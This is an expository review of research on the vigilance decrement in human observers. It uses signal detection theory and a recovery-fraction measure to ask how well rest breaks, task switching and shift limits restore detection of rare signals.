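# Rest breaks, task rotation and shift limits as countermeasures to the vigilance decrement

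## What is the vigilance decrement, and what would it mean to reverse it?

The vigilance decrement is the tendency of people to detect fewer rare signals, or respond to them more slowly, the longer they keep watch. Psychologists first studied it in connection with the radar operators of the Second World War and have since looked for it in factory inspectors, air traffic controllers, long-distance drivers, radiologists and airport baggage screeners. Nearly everything these people look at is harmless, and the worry is that they miss more of the exceptions as their time on task (the minutes of uninterrupted work at the detection task) increases. Employers and regulators have responded with rest breaks, rotation to other duties, and limits on the length of a session or a shift, and workers have used coffee. People now do a similar job when they supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry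 out tasks on their own but stop before certain actions so that a person can allow or refuse each one.

A break can make such work more pleasant without making anyone better at it. To tell whether a break restores detection, we need to know what declined and from what level.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, observers on British aircraft patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. According to the National Academies' chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they had extensive training and good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem, using a clock in place of the radar. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* (2022) describes a 6-inch pointer on a plain white surface that moved the same small distance every second and, rarely,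 skipped a step. Observers had to report these double jumps, and some sessions lasted two hours.

Accounts differ on how often the pointer made a double jump. Shalev gives 12 in 20 minutes. Millisecond's *Macworth Clock Vigilance Test* (2011), the manual for a software version, gives 12 in 30 minutes. A case report on brain stimulation in children, *The effect of transcranial alternating current stimulation on cognitive flexibility and attention*, gives 12 in 30 seconds, which must be a slip, since signals every two or three seconds would not be rare. The other two figures are compatible. Millisecond follows a computerised clock test by Lichstein and colleagues (2000), in which all 12 signals fall in the first 20 minutes of each half hour. If Mackworth did the same, a two-hour watch contained 48 signals among some 7,200 movements of the pointer, or one in 150.

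Detection fell early in the two-hour session. The National Academies put the loss at about 10 percent after half an hour, followed by a slower decline, while Shalev calls the drop drastic and says performance stayed low to the end. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals. He found that the loss was rapid and essentially complete in about 35 minutes, and that it was small for stationary signals such as a spot of light. Moving signals like the clock hand produced bigger losses, which he attributed to tired eyes on top of any failure of attention.

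Teichner also objected that investigators mostly reported hits per 10, 20 or 30 minutes, in some cases because they presented too few signals to do otherwise, and that averages over such long stretches hide the steepest part of the fall. The familiar phrase "after the first half hour" therefore marks when the loss shows up in the averages, but the loss starts sooner. According to the National Academies, at least half of it comes within the first 15 minutes, so a break at minute 30 would come after most of the loss. Detection falls even faster in some tasks. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes one in which people watch a stream of images and pick out those shown for 1,120 milliseconds instead of 800, and detection drops within three minutes.

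Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individual observers seldom follow the smooth curve seen in groups, and that some watches show no decline at all. They mention mammogram readers whose ability to spot signs of cancer held steady over time. They also distinguish between spotting a rare target among lookalikes and reacting quickly to a signal that always calls for the same response, both of which are called "vigilance". Caffeine and exercise affect these two abilities differently, which is a reason not to take faster reactions as proof of better detection.

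Mackworth already had ways to counter the decrement, including a half-hour break and a dose of amphetamine, but he could not measure what change in the observer's judgement they counteracted.

### Hits, false alarms and the two numbers behind them

The hit rate, H, is the share of real targets that the observer reports. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless items that the observer reports as targets. A falling hit rate on its own is ambiguous, because the observer may be seeing worse or may have become more reluctant to report targets.

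Signal detection theory, which entered vigilance research in the early 1960s, pulls these apart. It assumes that every item gives the observer some amount of evidence for a target. Targets give more on average, but the amounts vary, so the bell curve for targets and the bell curve for harmless items overlap. The observer sets a cut-off somewhere along the scale and reports whatever exceeds it. Two numbers then describe performance:

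d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.05) is −1.645. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations. It measures how well the observer tells targets from non-targets, regardless of how ready they are to report one. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A higher c means fewer reports, both correct and false.

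An observer might begin a watch with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, which gives a d′ of 0.842 + 1.645 = 2.49 and a c of 0.40. Later in the watch, the hit rate is 0.65 and the false alarm rate is 0.02, so z(H) is 0.385 and z(F) is −2.054, which gives a d′ of 2.44 and a c of 0.83. The observer now misses 35 targets in 100 instead of 20, mainly because they need more evidence before reporting one. They can still tell a target from a harmless item almost as well as before.

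The same drop in hits can have other causes. The next table compares the example with two invented alternatives. In one, the observer sees less well but keeps the same criterion. In the other, the observer stops watching for 19 percent of the time and otherwise performs as before.

| State of the observer | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Stricter criterion | 0.65 | 0.02 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
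| Lower sensitivity, same criterion | 0.65 | 0.12 | 1.57 | 0.40 |
| Not watching 19% of the time | 0.65 | 0.04 | 2.13 | 0.68 |

Counting only hits would make the last three rows look identical. The bottom row is the easiest to misinterpret, because an observer who looks away produces neither hits nor false alarms during that time. The formulas don't account for looking away, so they treat it as a small loss of sensitivity and a slight increase in caution.

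### Which of them changes?

Hits and false alarms both generally decline during a watch. A loss of sensitivity alone can't explain this, because it would raise false alarms. Researchers have disputed the cause since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decrement to a stricter criterion. That same year, J. Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell when they used a clock hand that swept continuously and occasionally paused. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount this history at length and note that hits did not decline in Broadbent and Gregory's experiment, which is awkward for their account.

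In 1979, Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile the results. His listeners heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some had to detect a tone inside a burst of noise, so each sound contained all the information they needed. Others had to detect when a tone was slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in every combination of task and rate, but sensitivity fell only when listeners had to rely on memory and the sounds came at the faster rate.

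A meta-analysis by See and colleagues (1995) challenged this account. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, and expressed the change in sensitivity from the first to the last period of each watch as a standardised effect size. The average was a drop of 0.71, and the vast majority of conditions showed a drop. Parasuraman's scheme predicted no loss of sensitivity in slow tasks without any load on memory, but these averaged a drop of 0.91 when the signal was a physical change, such as in brightness or loudness, though only seven conditions fell in that group. See and colleagues concluded that observers become less able to distinguish signals from non-signals in a much wider range of tasks than previously thought.

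Most of these observers, however, hardly ever raise a false alarm. Thomson and colleagues based their later criticism on this, and Skinner and Giesbrecht restate the argument: once false alarms are at or near zero, a stricter criterion cannot lower them further, so the only visible effect is a loss of hits, which the formula for d′ treats as lost sensitivity. Because z(0) is infinite, analysts have to replace a false-alarm rate of zero with another value, and Millisecond uses 0.005. If an observer's hit rate falls from 0.80 to 0.65 with no false alarms in either period, d′ then falls from 3.42 to 2.96. That looks like a substantial loss of sensitivity, but a stricter criterion alone could have caused it.

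Thomson and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people watched a list of words for four-legged creatures. For one group, the list included creatures without four legs as lures, which people could mistake for targets. Sensitivity appeared to fall when calculated from all the responses, but when calculated from only the targets and lures, it held steady while the criterion still became stricter. Fraulini and colleagues have objected to both the theory and the method, and Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson's group left out large parts of the literature.

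More recent work avoids the formulas by varying the strength of the signal. An observer who has lost sensitivity does worse mainly on weak signals, while one who has stopped looking also misses obvious ones. The first study of this kind that Klein and Feltmate describe found changes in sensitivity, criterion and outright lapses. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies with the same approach confirmed only the changes in criterion and lapses. Klein and Feltmate still think it wrong to dismiss lost sensitivity for all tasks, and want the old classification of tasks redone with methods that cannot themselves produce the result. That seems fair. The stricter criterion is the best-supported part of the decrement, followed by lapses. A real loss of sensitivity is plausible for fast tasks that rely on memory, but its size in other tasks is unknown. Teichner thought false alarms so scarce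 in vigilance experiments that he left signal detection measures out of his analysis.

People may grow stricter about reporting targets because they are learning how often targets appear. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies which suggests that observers start out expecting too many targets and reduce their reports to match what turns up. Laboratory practice may encourage this mistake. Teichner observed that experimenters generally give a short practice run in which signals are much more frequent than in the watch itself. A screener who has spent five years at the same checkpoint has no such mistake to correct. So some of the decrement in student volunteers may not carry over to professionals, and there is no obvious reason why a rest should undo that part.

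### Three explanations, and what each predicts for a break

The depletion account holds that watching for rare events is hard work that draws on a limited mental reserve faster than it refills. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) defended the view that vigilance is effortful against the idea that observers drift into mindlessness. They used questionnaires to measure workload and stress in both a traditional task and one that other researchers had designed to promote mindless responding. If the depletion account is right, a break works because it stops the demand on the reserve. A longer break should then restore more than a short one, and switching to another task that draws on the same reserve should restore little. Fast or difficult tasks should require breaks sooner.

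Other researchers think performance declines because the task is too unstimulating. Observers get bored, and their attention wanders to their own thoughts. In support of this, people report more off-task thinking as a session goes on, and some experiments find worse performance on an undemanding task alone than on two tasks together. If these researchers are right, a break helps by providing a change. A brief interruption could help as much as a long one, a different and livelier task could help more than rest, and ten minutes in an empty room might not help at all.

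The third possibility is that observers reduce their effort because it no longer seems worthwhile. Rubinstein's dynamic-allocation theory holds that people retain the capacity throughout but deliberately put less of it into a task in which almost every item turns out to be harmless. Hemmerich and colleagues describe closely related accounts. In the opportunity-cost model, people weigh the benefit of continuing against whatever else they could be doing, though they aren't necessarily aware of it, so "deliberate" may be too strong a word. In the resource-control account, the mind wanders by default, and the control that keeps it on the task weakens as people settle into less effortful ways of doing it. On any of these accounts, a break helps only insofar as it changes how worthwhile the observer thinks the effort is. Someone who returns to the same stream of harmless items should soon reduce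 their effort again. Rewards or feedback could raise detection without any rest.

All three accounts expect some benefit from an ordinary break, so comparing rest with no rest cannot show which is right. A result from Mackworth's own laboratory is more informative. In one version of the two-hour watch, observers also waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Shalev reports that performance then increased sharply. If the observers had simply used up a mental reserve, the message should not have restored it. The improvement fits the effort-saving account well, and it also fits understimulation, since the call was the only interesting event in an hour. It does not rule out depletion, because one recent proposal holds that the brain keeps a store of fuel that it releases only when the task seems worth it, so a tired observer could still perform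 well for a short time. Hemmerich and colleagues note that rewards, too, have improved detection only briefly.

Klein and Feltmate suspect that several mechanisms contribute to the vigilance decrement at once, in proportions that differ from task to task. If so, a break that works for a radar watch might not work for baggage X-ray screening.

### The recovery fraction

To compare countermeasures across experiments one needs a common scale. The recovery fraction is the part of the lost hit rate that a countermeasure brings back:

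recovery fraction = (hit rate after − hit rate before) / (hit rate at start − hit rate before)

"Before" and "after" refer to the countermeasure, and "start" to the beginning of the watch. Suppose the hit rate starts at 0.80, has dropped to 0.65 by the time of the break, and is 0.77 afterwards. The break has recovered 0.12 of the 0.15 lost, a fraction of 0.8. The fraction is 0 if the break did nothing and 1 if it restored the starting level. It can also fall outside that range, for instance below 0 if the hit rate keeps falling, or above 1 if practice raises the hit rate past its starting level.

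The fraction is only as accurate as the starting hit rate used to calculate it. Teichner complained that few of the studies he pooled established how well observers could detect the signal when fresh. An average over the first 20 or 30 minutes already includes part of the decline. If the true starting level in the example was 0.85, the break recovered 0.12 out of 0.20, and the fraction drops from 0.8 to 0.6. The fraction is also unreliable when there are few signals. With 12 signals in a half hour, one more or one fewer detection changes an observer's hit rate by 0.08, which is more than half of the measured loss in the example. Fractions for single observers are therefore almost meaningless, and only group averages are worth using.

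A high recovery fraction can also overstate the benefit of a break, so it needs to be reported with the false alarm rates. If hits rise from 0.65 to 0.77 after a break while false alarms rise from 0.02 to about 0.045, d′ has not changed, and the observer has only become more willing to report a signal. A checkpoint manager may want that, but an instruction to report more doubtful cases might have produced the same hit and false alarm rates without a break.

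The recovery fraction also doesn't cover misses caused by the rarity of targets. When only a small share of items contain a target (low prevalence), people become reluctant to report one. Baddeley and Colquhoun varied this share between 2 and 36 percent, and hits and false alarms both rose with it. An observer who knows from experience that targets are rare is reluctant from the first minute of the watch. Suppose this observer would catch 90 out of 100 targets if they were common, but catches 80 at the start of a watch because they are rare. A break with a recovery fraction of 1 restores the 80, but not the ten missed because of rarity.

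## Does a rest break bring detection back?

Rest usually restores some of the lost detections, and in a few experiments nearly all of them, but the size of the recovery is seldom known precisely. The most useful experiments let one group rest while another keeps watching. Without the second group, researchers can't tell what would have happened if no one had rested, because the decline slows after the first half hour and people sometimes improve without a break.

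According to Klein and Feltmate, Mackworth found with his clock test that either a half-hour rest or a telephone call could reduce or eliminate the decrement, so the recovery fraction could be anywhere from just above 0 to 1. Their review doesn't give the number of observers or the hit rates. It also says that urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect, which is hard to reconcile with Shalev's account of the telephone message as an encouragement to try harder. Perhaps the interruption mattered more than the encouragement. If so, half an hour may be much longer than a break needs to be.

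An experiment by Jenkins (1958) had a similar result. His observers watched for double steps on a clock like Mackworth's while also pressing a button whenever a light flashed. In a group that worked without a pause, detection fell and the button presses became slower. Klein and Feltmate report that both effects were much smaller in a group interrupted for 30 seconds every 5 minutes. They give no figures for this experiment either, and they do not describe what people did during the interruptions.

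### Ten minutes off after every half hour

*Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) contains one of the oldest and best comparisons of rest with continuous watching. It describes 14 experiments with about 600 National Guard trainees at Fort Bliss, Texas. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth facing a ring of 20 red lamps. The lamps lit up one after another, completing 12 circuits a minute, so that a single light seemed to jump around the ring. A signal was a lamp that failed to light.

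Two of the experiments tested rest. In each, 20 trainees watched for 90 minutes without a break, and another 20 left their booths for 10 minutes after the first half hour and again after the second. One experiment had 24 signals an hour (one in every 600 steps of the light) and the other had 6 (one in every 2,400). In both, the hit rate of the trainees who rested stayed high and almost constant, while that of the others fell markedly. If breaks had no effect, differences this large would occur in fewer than one in a hundred experiments.

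Bergum and Lehr chart average hit rates for whole half hours, so the recovery fraction has to be inferred. Suppose the hit rate falls from 0.90 to 0.78 in the first 15 minutes of a watch and to 0.70 by minute 30, averaging 0.79. If a break restored no detection, the next half hour would start at 0.70 and average no more than that. With full recovery, the same decline would repeat and the average would again be 0.79. The trainees' nearly constant averages suggest a recovery fraction close to 1 when they returned to the booth, but the same reasoning implies that detection fell again during each half hour.

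The benefit is better established than its size. With 6 signals an hour, each trainee met only three in a half hour, so an individual hit rate could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. A group of 20 met 60 signals in that time, so at a true hit rate of 80 percent, chance alone would give the group average a standard error of 5 percentage points, even if all the trainees were equally good. Bergum and Lehr also analysed hits and response times but not false alarms in these two experiments, so the rested trainees may have seen the missing lamps better or just pressed the button more readily.

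Rest was one of three measures that worked well, and supervision was another. In the supervision experiment, a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant visited each of 20 trainees about four times during a 135-minute watch and pointed out any signals the trainee missed. These trainees detected significantly more signals than 20 others who were not visited, although detection declined in both groups. The colonel was no more effective than the sergeant.

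The third was to put two people in front of the same display and let them talk about the signals. These pairs kept up a high hit rate for 90 minutes, but Bergum and Lehr scored detections by pair, and two people together will catch more signals than one person even if neither improves. If each catches 70 percent and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 91 percent. When pairs could talk about anything except the signals, each person did not do significantly better than people working alone.

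The last experiment combined these measures in a 150-minute watch. Supervised pairs who took no breaks ranked first and supervised individuals who took four 10-minute breaks ranked last, but the differences between the four combinations were not significant. The design also put rest at a disadvantage, because the members of a pair took their breaks at different times, so a pair with breaks often had only one observer on watch. No group watched without any of these measures, so the experiment cannot show how much rest added.

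Detection can also recover without rest. In another experiment, Bergum and Lehr told 20 trainees how long the session would last and let them keep their wristwatches on. Their detections rose by 18 percent from the fourth fifth of the 135-minute session to the last, while trainees who did not know when they would finish showed no change. (Over the whole session, the informed group tended to do slightly worse.) So people who have been missing signals for well over an hour can still detect more when they know the end is near. Scheduled breaks divide a long watch into short spells with known ends, and some of their benefit may come from knowing when each spell will end rather than from the rest itself.

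### Five minutes off in a forty-minute task

Later experimenters have mostly used shorter sessions with a single break. In *Use of Vibrotactile Stimulation for Sustaining Attention of UAV Operators*, Aghaei, Burns and Morita (2011) looked for a way to keep drone operators attentive and included a rest break, the established remedy, for comparison. They tested 98 people at the University of Waterloo in a 40-minute task. Half listened to bursts of noise and had to report the slightly shorter ones. The others watched a bar flash on a screen and had to report the slightly shorter flashes. Each 10-minute block had 10 targets among 400 items. After 30 minutes, the rest groups left the room for 5 minutes while the control groups carried on.

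In both tasks, the rest groups' hit rates fell over the first three blocks and rose in the fourth, while the control groups' hit rates kept falling. The rest group ended with significantly more hits than the control group in the sound task but not in the visual task, so the statistics do not fully support the conclusion that rest worked in both senses. The groups were also small, with 11 people in the rest group for sound, 14 in the rest group for vision and 12 in each control group. With 10 targets per person in the last block, a group of 11 meets 110 targets. Two such groups with the same true hit rate of 0.80 would often differ by 5 percentage points by chance, even before allowing for differences between people. Aghaei and colleagues presented these results as preliminary and planned to test another 102 people.

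McGarry, Neilson and colleagues (2023) report a less encouraging result in *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*. They asked 32 people to watch a simulated pressure gauge for 30 minutes and report when the needle had moved 2.5 degrees clockwise, which it did on 10 percent of presentations. One group saw 15 presentations a minute and the other about 50. Everyone then spent a break of 5 minutes and 48 seconds looking at pictures of nature or cities on the screen, before doing the task for another 10 minutes.

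The sensitivity measure, A, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. The table gives its average values and the median response times to targets.

| 10-minute block | A, slow task | A, fast task | Response time, slow task | Response time, fast task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 702 ms | 636 ms |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 743 ms | 660 ms |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 770 ms | 673 ms |
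| 4, after the break | 0.91 | 0.85 | 745 ms | 642 ms |

Sensitivity in the block after the break was still significantly lower than in the first block, and not significantly higher than just before the break. Applying the recovery formula to A instead of the hit rate gives 0 for the slow task and 0.5 for the fast one. The 0.5 is very unreliable because it is based on a gain of 0.01 after a loss of 0.02, and rounding alone could move it most of the way to 0 or past 1.

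The break may still have helped. Everyone in the experiment had one, and the last block might have been worse without it. During the break, participants stayed at the screen where they had been watching the gauge, whereas Bergum and Lehr, and Aghaei and colleagues, had people get up and leave. That difference may partly explain the weaker result, but the tasks differed in too many other ways to be sure.

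The most recent of these experiments is in *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, a 2025 conference paper by Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki. In their task, digits appear about once a second, and people press a key for every digit except 3, which appears one time in seven. Halfway through, 15 people watched a three-minute film of landscapes while 13 continued with the digits. A further 17 did a different task, which belongs with the evidence on rotation. Accuracy fell significantly in the group that continued and held roughly steady in the group that rested. But when Chen and colleagues compared these two changes directly, the difference was not significant (p = .10), so the evidence that the break helped is weaker than the separate results suggest.

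They found a clearer effect when they combined speed and accuracy in a drift-diffusion model, which treats each decision as a build-up of evidence towards one of two limits, here pressing the key or holding back. The "drift rate" is the speed of the build-up. For the digit 3, the drift rate fell by 0.60 in the group without a break and by 0.07 in the group that rested, a significant difference.

The task has drawbacks as a test of watchkeeping, though. People press constantly and must occasionally stop themselves, whereas watchkeepers wait for a rare target. Klein and Feltmate cite a recent judgement that the task's digits are too easy to tell apart to test vigilance well. Chen and colleagues also stopped everyone about every 45 seconds to ask whether their mind was on the task. If Jenkins was right about brief interruptions, even the group "without a break" got some relief.

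Put side by side, the experiments support a benefit but rarely give a number for it:

| Experiment | People, rest against no rest | Targets | Break | Recovery fraction for hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackworth's clock, as Klein and Feltmate describe it | not stated | double jumps | half an hour | between 0 and 1 |
| Jenkins, as Klein and Feltmate describe it | not stated | double steps | 30 seconds every 5 minutes | above 0, no figures |
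| Bergum and Lehr, frequent signals | 20 against 20 | 12 per half hour | 10 minutes after each half hour | near 1, by inference |
| Bergum and Lehr, rare signals | 20 against 20 | 3 per half hour | 10 minutes after each half hour | near 1, by inference |
| Aghaei and colleagues, sound | 11 against 12 | 10 per 10 minutes | 5 minutes after 30 | above 0 |
| Aghaei and colleagues, vision | 14 against 12 | 10 per 10 minutes | 5 minutes after 30 | unclear |
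| McGarry and colleagues | 32, all with a break | 15 or 50 per 10 minutes | 5 min 48 s after 30 | 0 and 0.5, for sensitivity |
| Chen and colleagues | 15 against 13 | one digit in seven | 3 minutes at the midpoint | none; accuracy held |

### Better detection or more button presses?

Broadbent thought the decrement came mostly from a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Klein and Feltmate quote him as saying at a 1961 symposium that he strongly suspected rest pauses changed people's decision criteria but not their sensitivity (d′). If so, hits and false alarms should both rise after a break.

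In the sound task of Aghaei and colleagues, the rested listeners reported more of the real targets while their false alarms continued to decline. Their d′ in the last block was significantly higher than in any of the other groups that listened for sounds. The criterion in general kept getting stricter as the session went on, with no sign of loosening. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a break can do more than make people readier to respond, but it is fragile because false alarms were so rare. In the last block, listeners raised them to an average of 0.33 percent of harmless items, or about 1.3 per person, so a single extra press would change someone's d′ noticeably.

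A rise in d′ could also mean that the break reduced lapses, when people stop listening for a time, because the formulas count a lapse partly as lost sensitivity. Chen and colleagues found some evidence against that explanation. The share of "off-task" answers to their question rose as the session went on, and neither kind of break reduced it. In the moments before people said they were on task, the group that carried on lost significantly more accuracy than the group that rested, but the break made no detectable difference before "off-task" answers. This suggests that a break can improve people's attention while they are on task without keeping them on task more often. The evidence is tentative, because only 15 people rested and they reported their own attention by answering a yes-or-no question, but if it holds, an employer cannot count on breaks to prevent lapses.

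### Speed, effort and mood

Faster reactions after a break might indicate that it helped, and response times are easy to collect even when targets are rare. Early researchers thought this measure reasonable. Jenkins found that, on average, his observers detected the most signals and made the fewest false reports when they were responding quickly to the light. In a 1966 review, Buck concluded that slower reactions and missed signals reflect the same underlying change.

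In the experiments on rest, changes in response time did not match changes in detection well. Bergum and Lehr found a large difference in hits but no overall difference in response time. Aghaei and colleagues also found no difference in speed between their groups, even though detection had improved in one of them. In McGarry and colleagues' experiment, speed recovered proportionally more than sensitivity, although the differences in speed between blocks were not statistically significant. Response times recovered 31 of the 37 milliseconds lost in the fast task (84%) and 25 of 68 in the slow task (37%). A manager who looked only at speed would have missed the benefit in the Army experiments and might have overestimated it in McGarry's.

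The effects on how people feel are even less clear. Schumann, Steinborn and colleagues (2022) write in *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* that hardly anyone would dispute that breaks improve feelings or mental performance, and that field studies typically rely on self-reported mood and fatigue. In the laboratory, Aghaei and colleagues had people rate their workload after the session. Those who had rested gave the lowest ratings, but the difference was not significant. The ratings covered the whole session, including the 30 minutes before the break, so they may have been a poor measure of relief.

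### How long should a break be, and when?

Schumann and colleagues sort breaks into micro-breaks of less than 3 minutes, short breaks of 3 to 10 minutes, and long breaks of 30 to 60 minutes, which at work usually means lunch. Most experiments concern short breaks. None of the vigilance experiments above compared several fixed lengths and counted hits, so they don't show which length is best. McCormack came closest in 1958, when he interrupted a watch after 40 minutes and found that reactions became faster afterwards, and more so after a longer interruption. That fits the idea of a reserve that refills with time, but the finding concerns speed, and the Army results show that speed and detection don't always change together.

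Bergum and Lehr thought pauses shorter than 10 minutes might work equally well but didn't test this. Jenkins's 30-second interruptions make it plausible. Schumann and colleagues report that even very short pauses typically improve performance in continuous mental work such as adding or sorting. In some studies, people doing such work had occasional mental blocks after as little as 5 minutes. These tests require constant answers, so they measure small changes well. Watching for rare targets yields only one or two responses in the same time, so Schumann and colleagues consider it less reliable. A small benefit of a one-minute break could easily go unnoticed in a vigilance experiment with 10 targets per block.

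Schumann and colleagues note that the difficulty of getting back into a task after a long rest can outweigh the benefit. They also describe a dip in performance after lunch, particularly after a meal high in calories or carbohydrates, and sometimes a smaller one in the early afternoon even without food. A lunch hour is therefore a doubtful substitute for short breaks. They count time as rest only if people don't have to stay ready to respond, which rules out quiet periods at the screen.

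The timing of breaks matters because much of the loss comes early. In the invented watch above, the hit rate averaged 0.84 over the first 15 minutes and 0.74 over the next 15. If a break fully restored detection, resting every 15 minutes would keep the average at 0.84, compared with 0.79 for resting every 30. If Jenkins's result holds up, shorter breaks would be enough. The breaks in his schedule took up about a tenth of the session, while ten minutes after each half hour takes up a quarter. A half-hour rest after every half hour of watching would require two people for each screen.

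Little is known about how soon detection declines again after a break. Aghaei and colleagues and McGarry and colleagues both ended their experiments 10 minutes after the break and averaged over those minutes, which would hide a rapid relapse. Bergum and Lehr's experiment on feedback provides indirect evidence. In it, 60 trainees watched for an hour, rested for 20 minutes and watched for another hour and a half. Detection declined significantly in both sessions, so 20 minutes of rest evidently did not protect them for long. The experiments on rest found steady half-hour averages, as one would expect if each new spell of watching went much like the last. None of this evidence suggests that one good break maintains detection for the rest of a shift.

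### Letting people choose

Letting people decide how long to rest might help if they know when they are flagging. Waldfogle, Garibaldi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *'I need a break'* with three groups. One group chose the length of their break, the experimenters gave a second group breaks matched to those lengths, and a control group had no break. All three groups showed a vigilance decrement.

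People who chose their breaks responded more conservatively afterwards and raised fewer false alarms than people who had breaks of the same length imposed on them. Waldfogle and colleagues conclude that choice changes the criterion. A stricter criterion would help where false alarms are the main problem, but it also reduces hits unless sensitivity improves, so it would be a poor trade for an inspector looking for bombs.

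People in all three groups became less engaged and more distressed over the session, though less worried, so choice did not make the work pleasant either.

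## Does changing tasks work as well as resting?

Changing tasks can restore some of the detection performance that a rest restores, though usually less, and how much depends on the new task. Employers have a reason to want rotation to work as well as rest, because someone who rotates from a screen to other duties keeps doing useful work. If rotation restored detection fully, an employer could assign other work during the quarter of each cycle that Bergum and Lehr's trainees spent outside their booths, and would lose almost no working time.

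### Two digits in fifty minutes

*Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused* (Ariga and Lleras, 2011) makes the boldest claim for changing tasks, that a couple of very brief switches can prevent the decrement altogether. Ariga and Lleras gave 84 people a repetitive visual task lasting 50 minutes. The University of Illinois press release *Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find* describes the four groups. One group only did the task. Two others first memorised four digits and were told to respond if any of them appeared on the screen, but the digits appeared twice for one of these groups and never for the other. The last group saw the same digits but was told to ignore them.

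Performance declined in three of the groups. It held steady among the people who saw the digits and responded to them.

The other groups help to explain why. People who ignored the digits saw the same change on the screen, so novelty alone did not keep performance up. People who waited for digits that never came had the same numbers in memory, so remembering them was not enough either. The remaining difference was briefly dropping the main task to do something else. Ariga and Lleras call their explanation goal habituation. They suggest that a goal held in mind for too long fades, and that setting it aside and taking it up again refreshes it. We stop noticing the feel of clothes on our skin in a similar way, because the sensation never changes. On this view, attention does not run out, and even a short break works because it interrupts the task.

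A small lift in interest could also explain the result. The people who responded to the digits had been waiting for them, and their appearance may have broken up the task, much as the telephone message broke up the watch in Mackworth's laboratory. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of a refreshed goal. Its groups were also modest in size, at about 21 people each if participants were divided equally.

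### Larger tests of the same idea

A much larger experiment found no benefit. Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, tested 498 people on a visual vigilance task. Some briefly switched tasks, and others received cues unrelated to the task that were meant to interrupt a mindless state. All the groups lost sensitivity and slowed down to the same extent as the watch went on, and they reported similar workloads and amounts of off-task thinking. A Bayesian analysis, which compares the evidence for a difference with the evidence for none, found substantial evidence that the groups did not differ, which is a stronger result than failing to find an effect.

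Ross, Russell and Helton then tested switches and rests in the same experiment (*Effects of breaks and goal switches on the vigilance decrement*, 2014). Their observers judged the lengths of lines, a task in which sensitivity normally fell at a constant rate over time. Some observers had rests, some had goal switches, some had both and some had neither. The switches did not slow the decline. The first rest reversed it, but the second did not.

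Their 2014 experiment is not a strict replication because its interruptions, unlike those in the original, came late in the task. Ariga and Lleras claimed to prevent a decrement, whereas a late switch can only reverse one that has already set in. The result is still some evidence against the theory, because if taking up a goal again refreshes it, a late switch should still have produced some recovery.

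Both failures come from researchers who defend the depletion account, and the original success came from the researchers who proposed goal habituation. A test by people with no stake in either account would be more informative than another from either side. For now, the result from the sample of 498 makes it unsafe to rely on momentary task switches to keep a watchkeeper alert.

### Five ways to spend 106 seconds

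A momentary switch is very different from rotation, in which people spend time on the second task. *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) reports two experiments, with 787 students in total, that came closer to rotation. A small black oval flashed on the screen every 1.2 seconds, and students had to press a key if it appeared 25 millimetres from the centre instead of the usual 20. The task is hard and fast-paced, and performance declines within minutes.

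In the first experiment, 266 students did the task for 106 seconds, spent the next 106 seconds in one of three ways, and then did the task again for 53 seconds. One group rested. Another did a different vigilance task, watching for an occasional O in a stream of Ds and backwards Ds. The third continued the oval task.

Sensitivity, measured as A′ on the same scale as the A in McGarry's experiment, rose by 0.016 after the rest. It fell by 0.025 in the group that carried on and by 0.024 in the group that switched to the letters, so changing tasks made almost no difference to detection. It did help with speed. Responses slowed by 70 milliseconds in the group that carried on, by 33 after the letters and by 18 after the rest. Judged by response times alone, switching to the letters gave about 70 percent of the benefit of resting.

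The second experiment had 521 students, doubled the length of the spells on the ovals, and added two memory tasks. In the verbal task, four capital letters appeared briefly, followed by a lowercase letter, and people pressed a key if it matched one of the four. In the spatial task, three dots appeared briefly, followed by a circle, and people pressed the key if it appeared where a dot had been. The next table compares performance just before and just after the interruption. The last column shows what percentage of resting's advantage in A′ over carrying on each task achieved.

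| Activity during the interruption | People | Change in A′ | Change in response time | Share of rest's benefit for A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 130 | +0.053 | −12 ms | 100% |
| Verbal memory | 96 | +0.024 | +4 ms | 70% |
| Watching letters | 95 | +0.004 | +25 ms | 49% |
| Spatial memory | 91 | −0.011 | +18 ms | 33% |
| Carrying on | 109 | −0.043 | +41 ms | 0% |

Rest brought A′ up to 0.913, slightly above the starting average of 0.900 across all groups. So less than two minutes of rest was enough for a full recovery after a few minutes of work. A countdown showed the resting students how much time was left. Helton and Russell think this matters because people who don't know when a break will end may spend it watching for the end, which makes the break another vigilance task.

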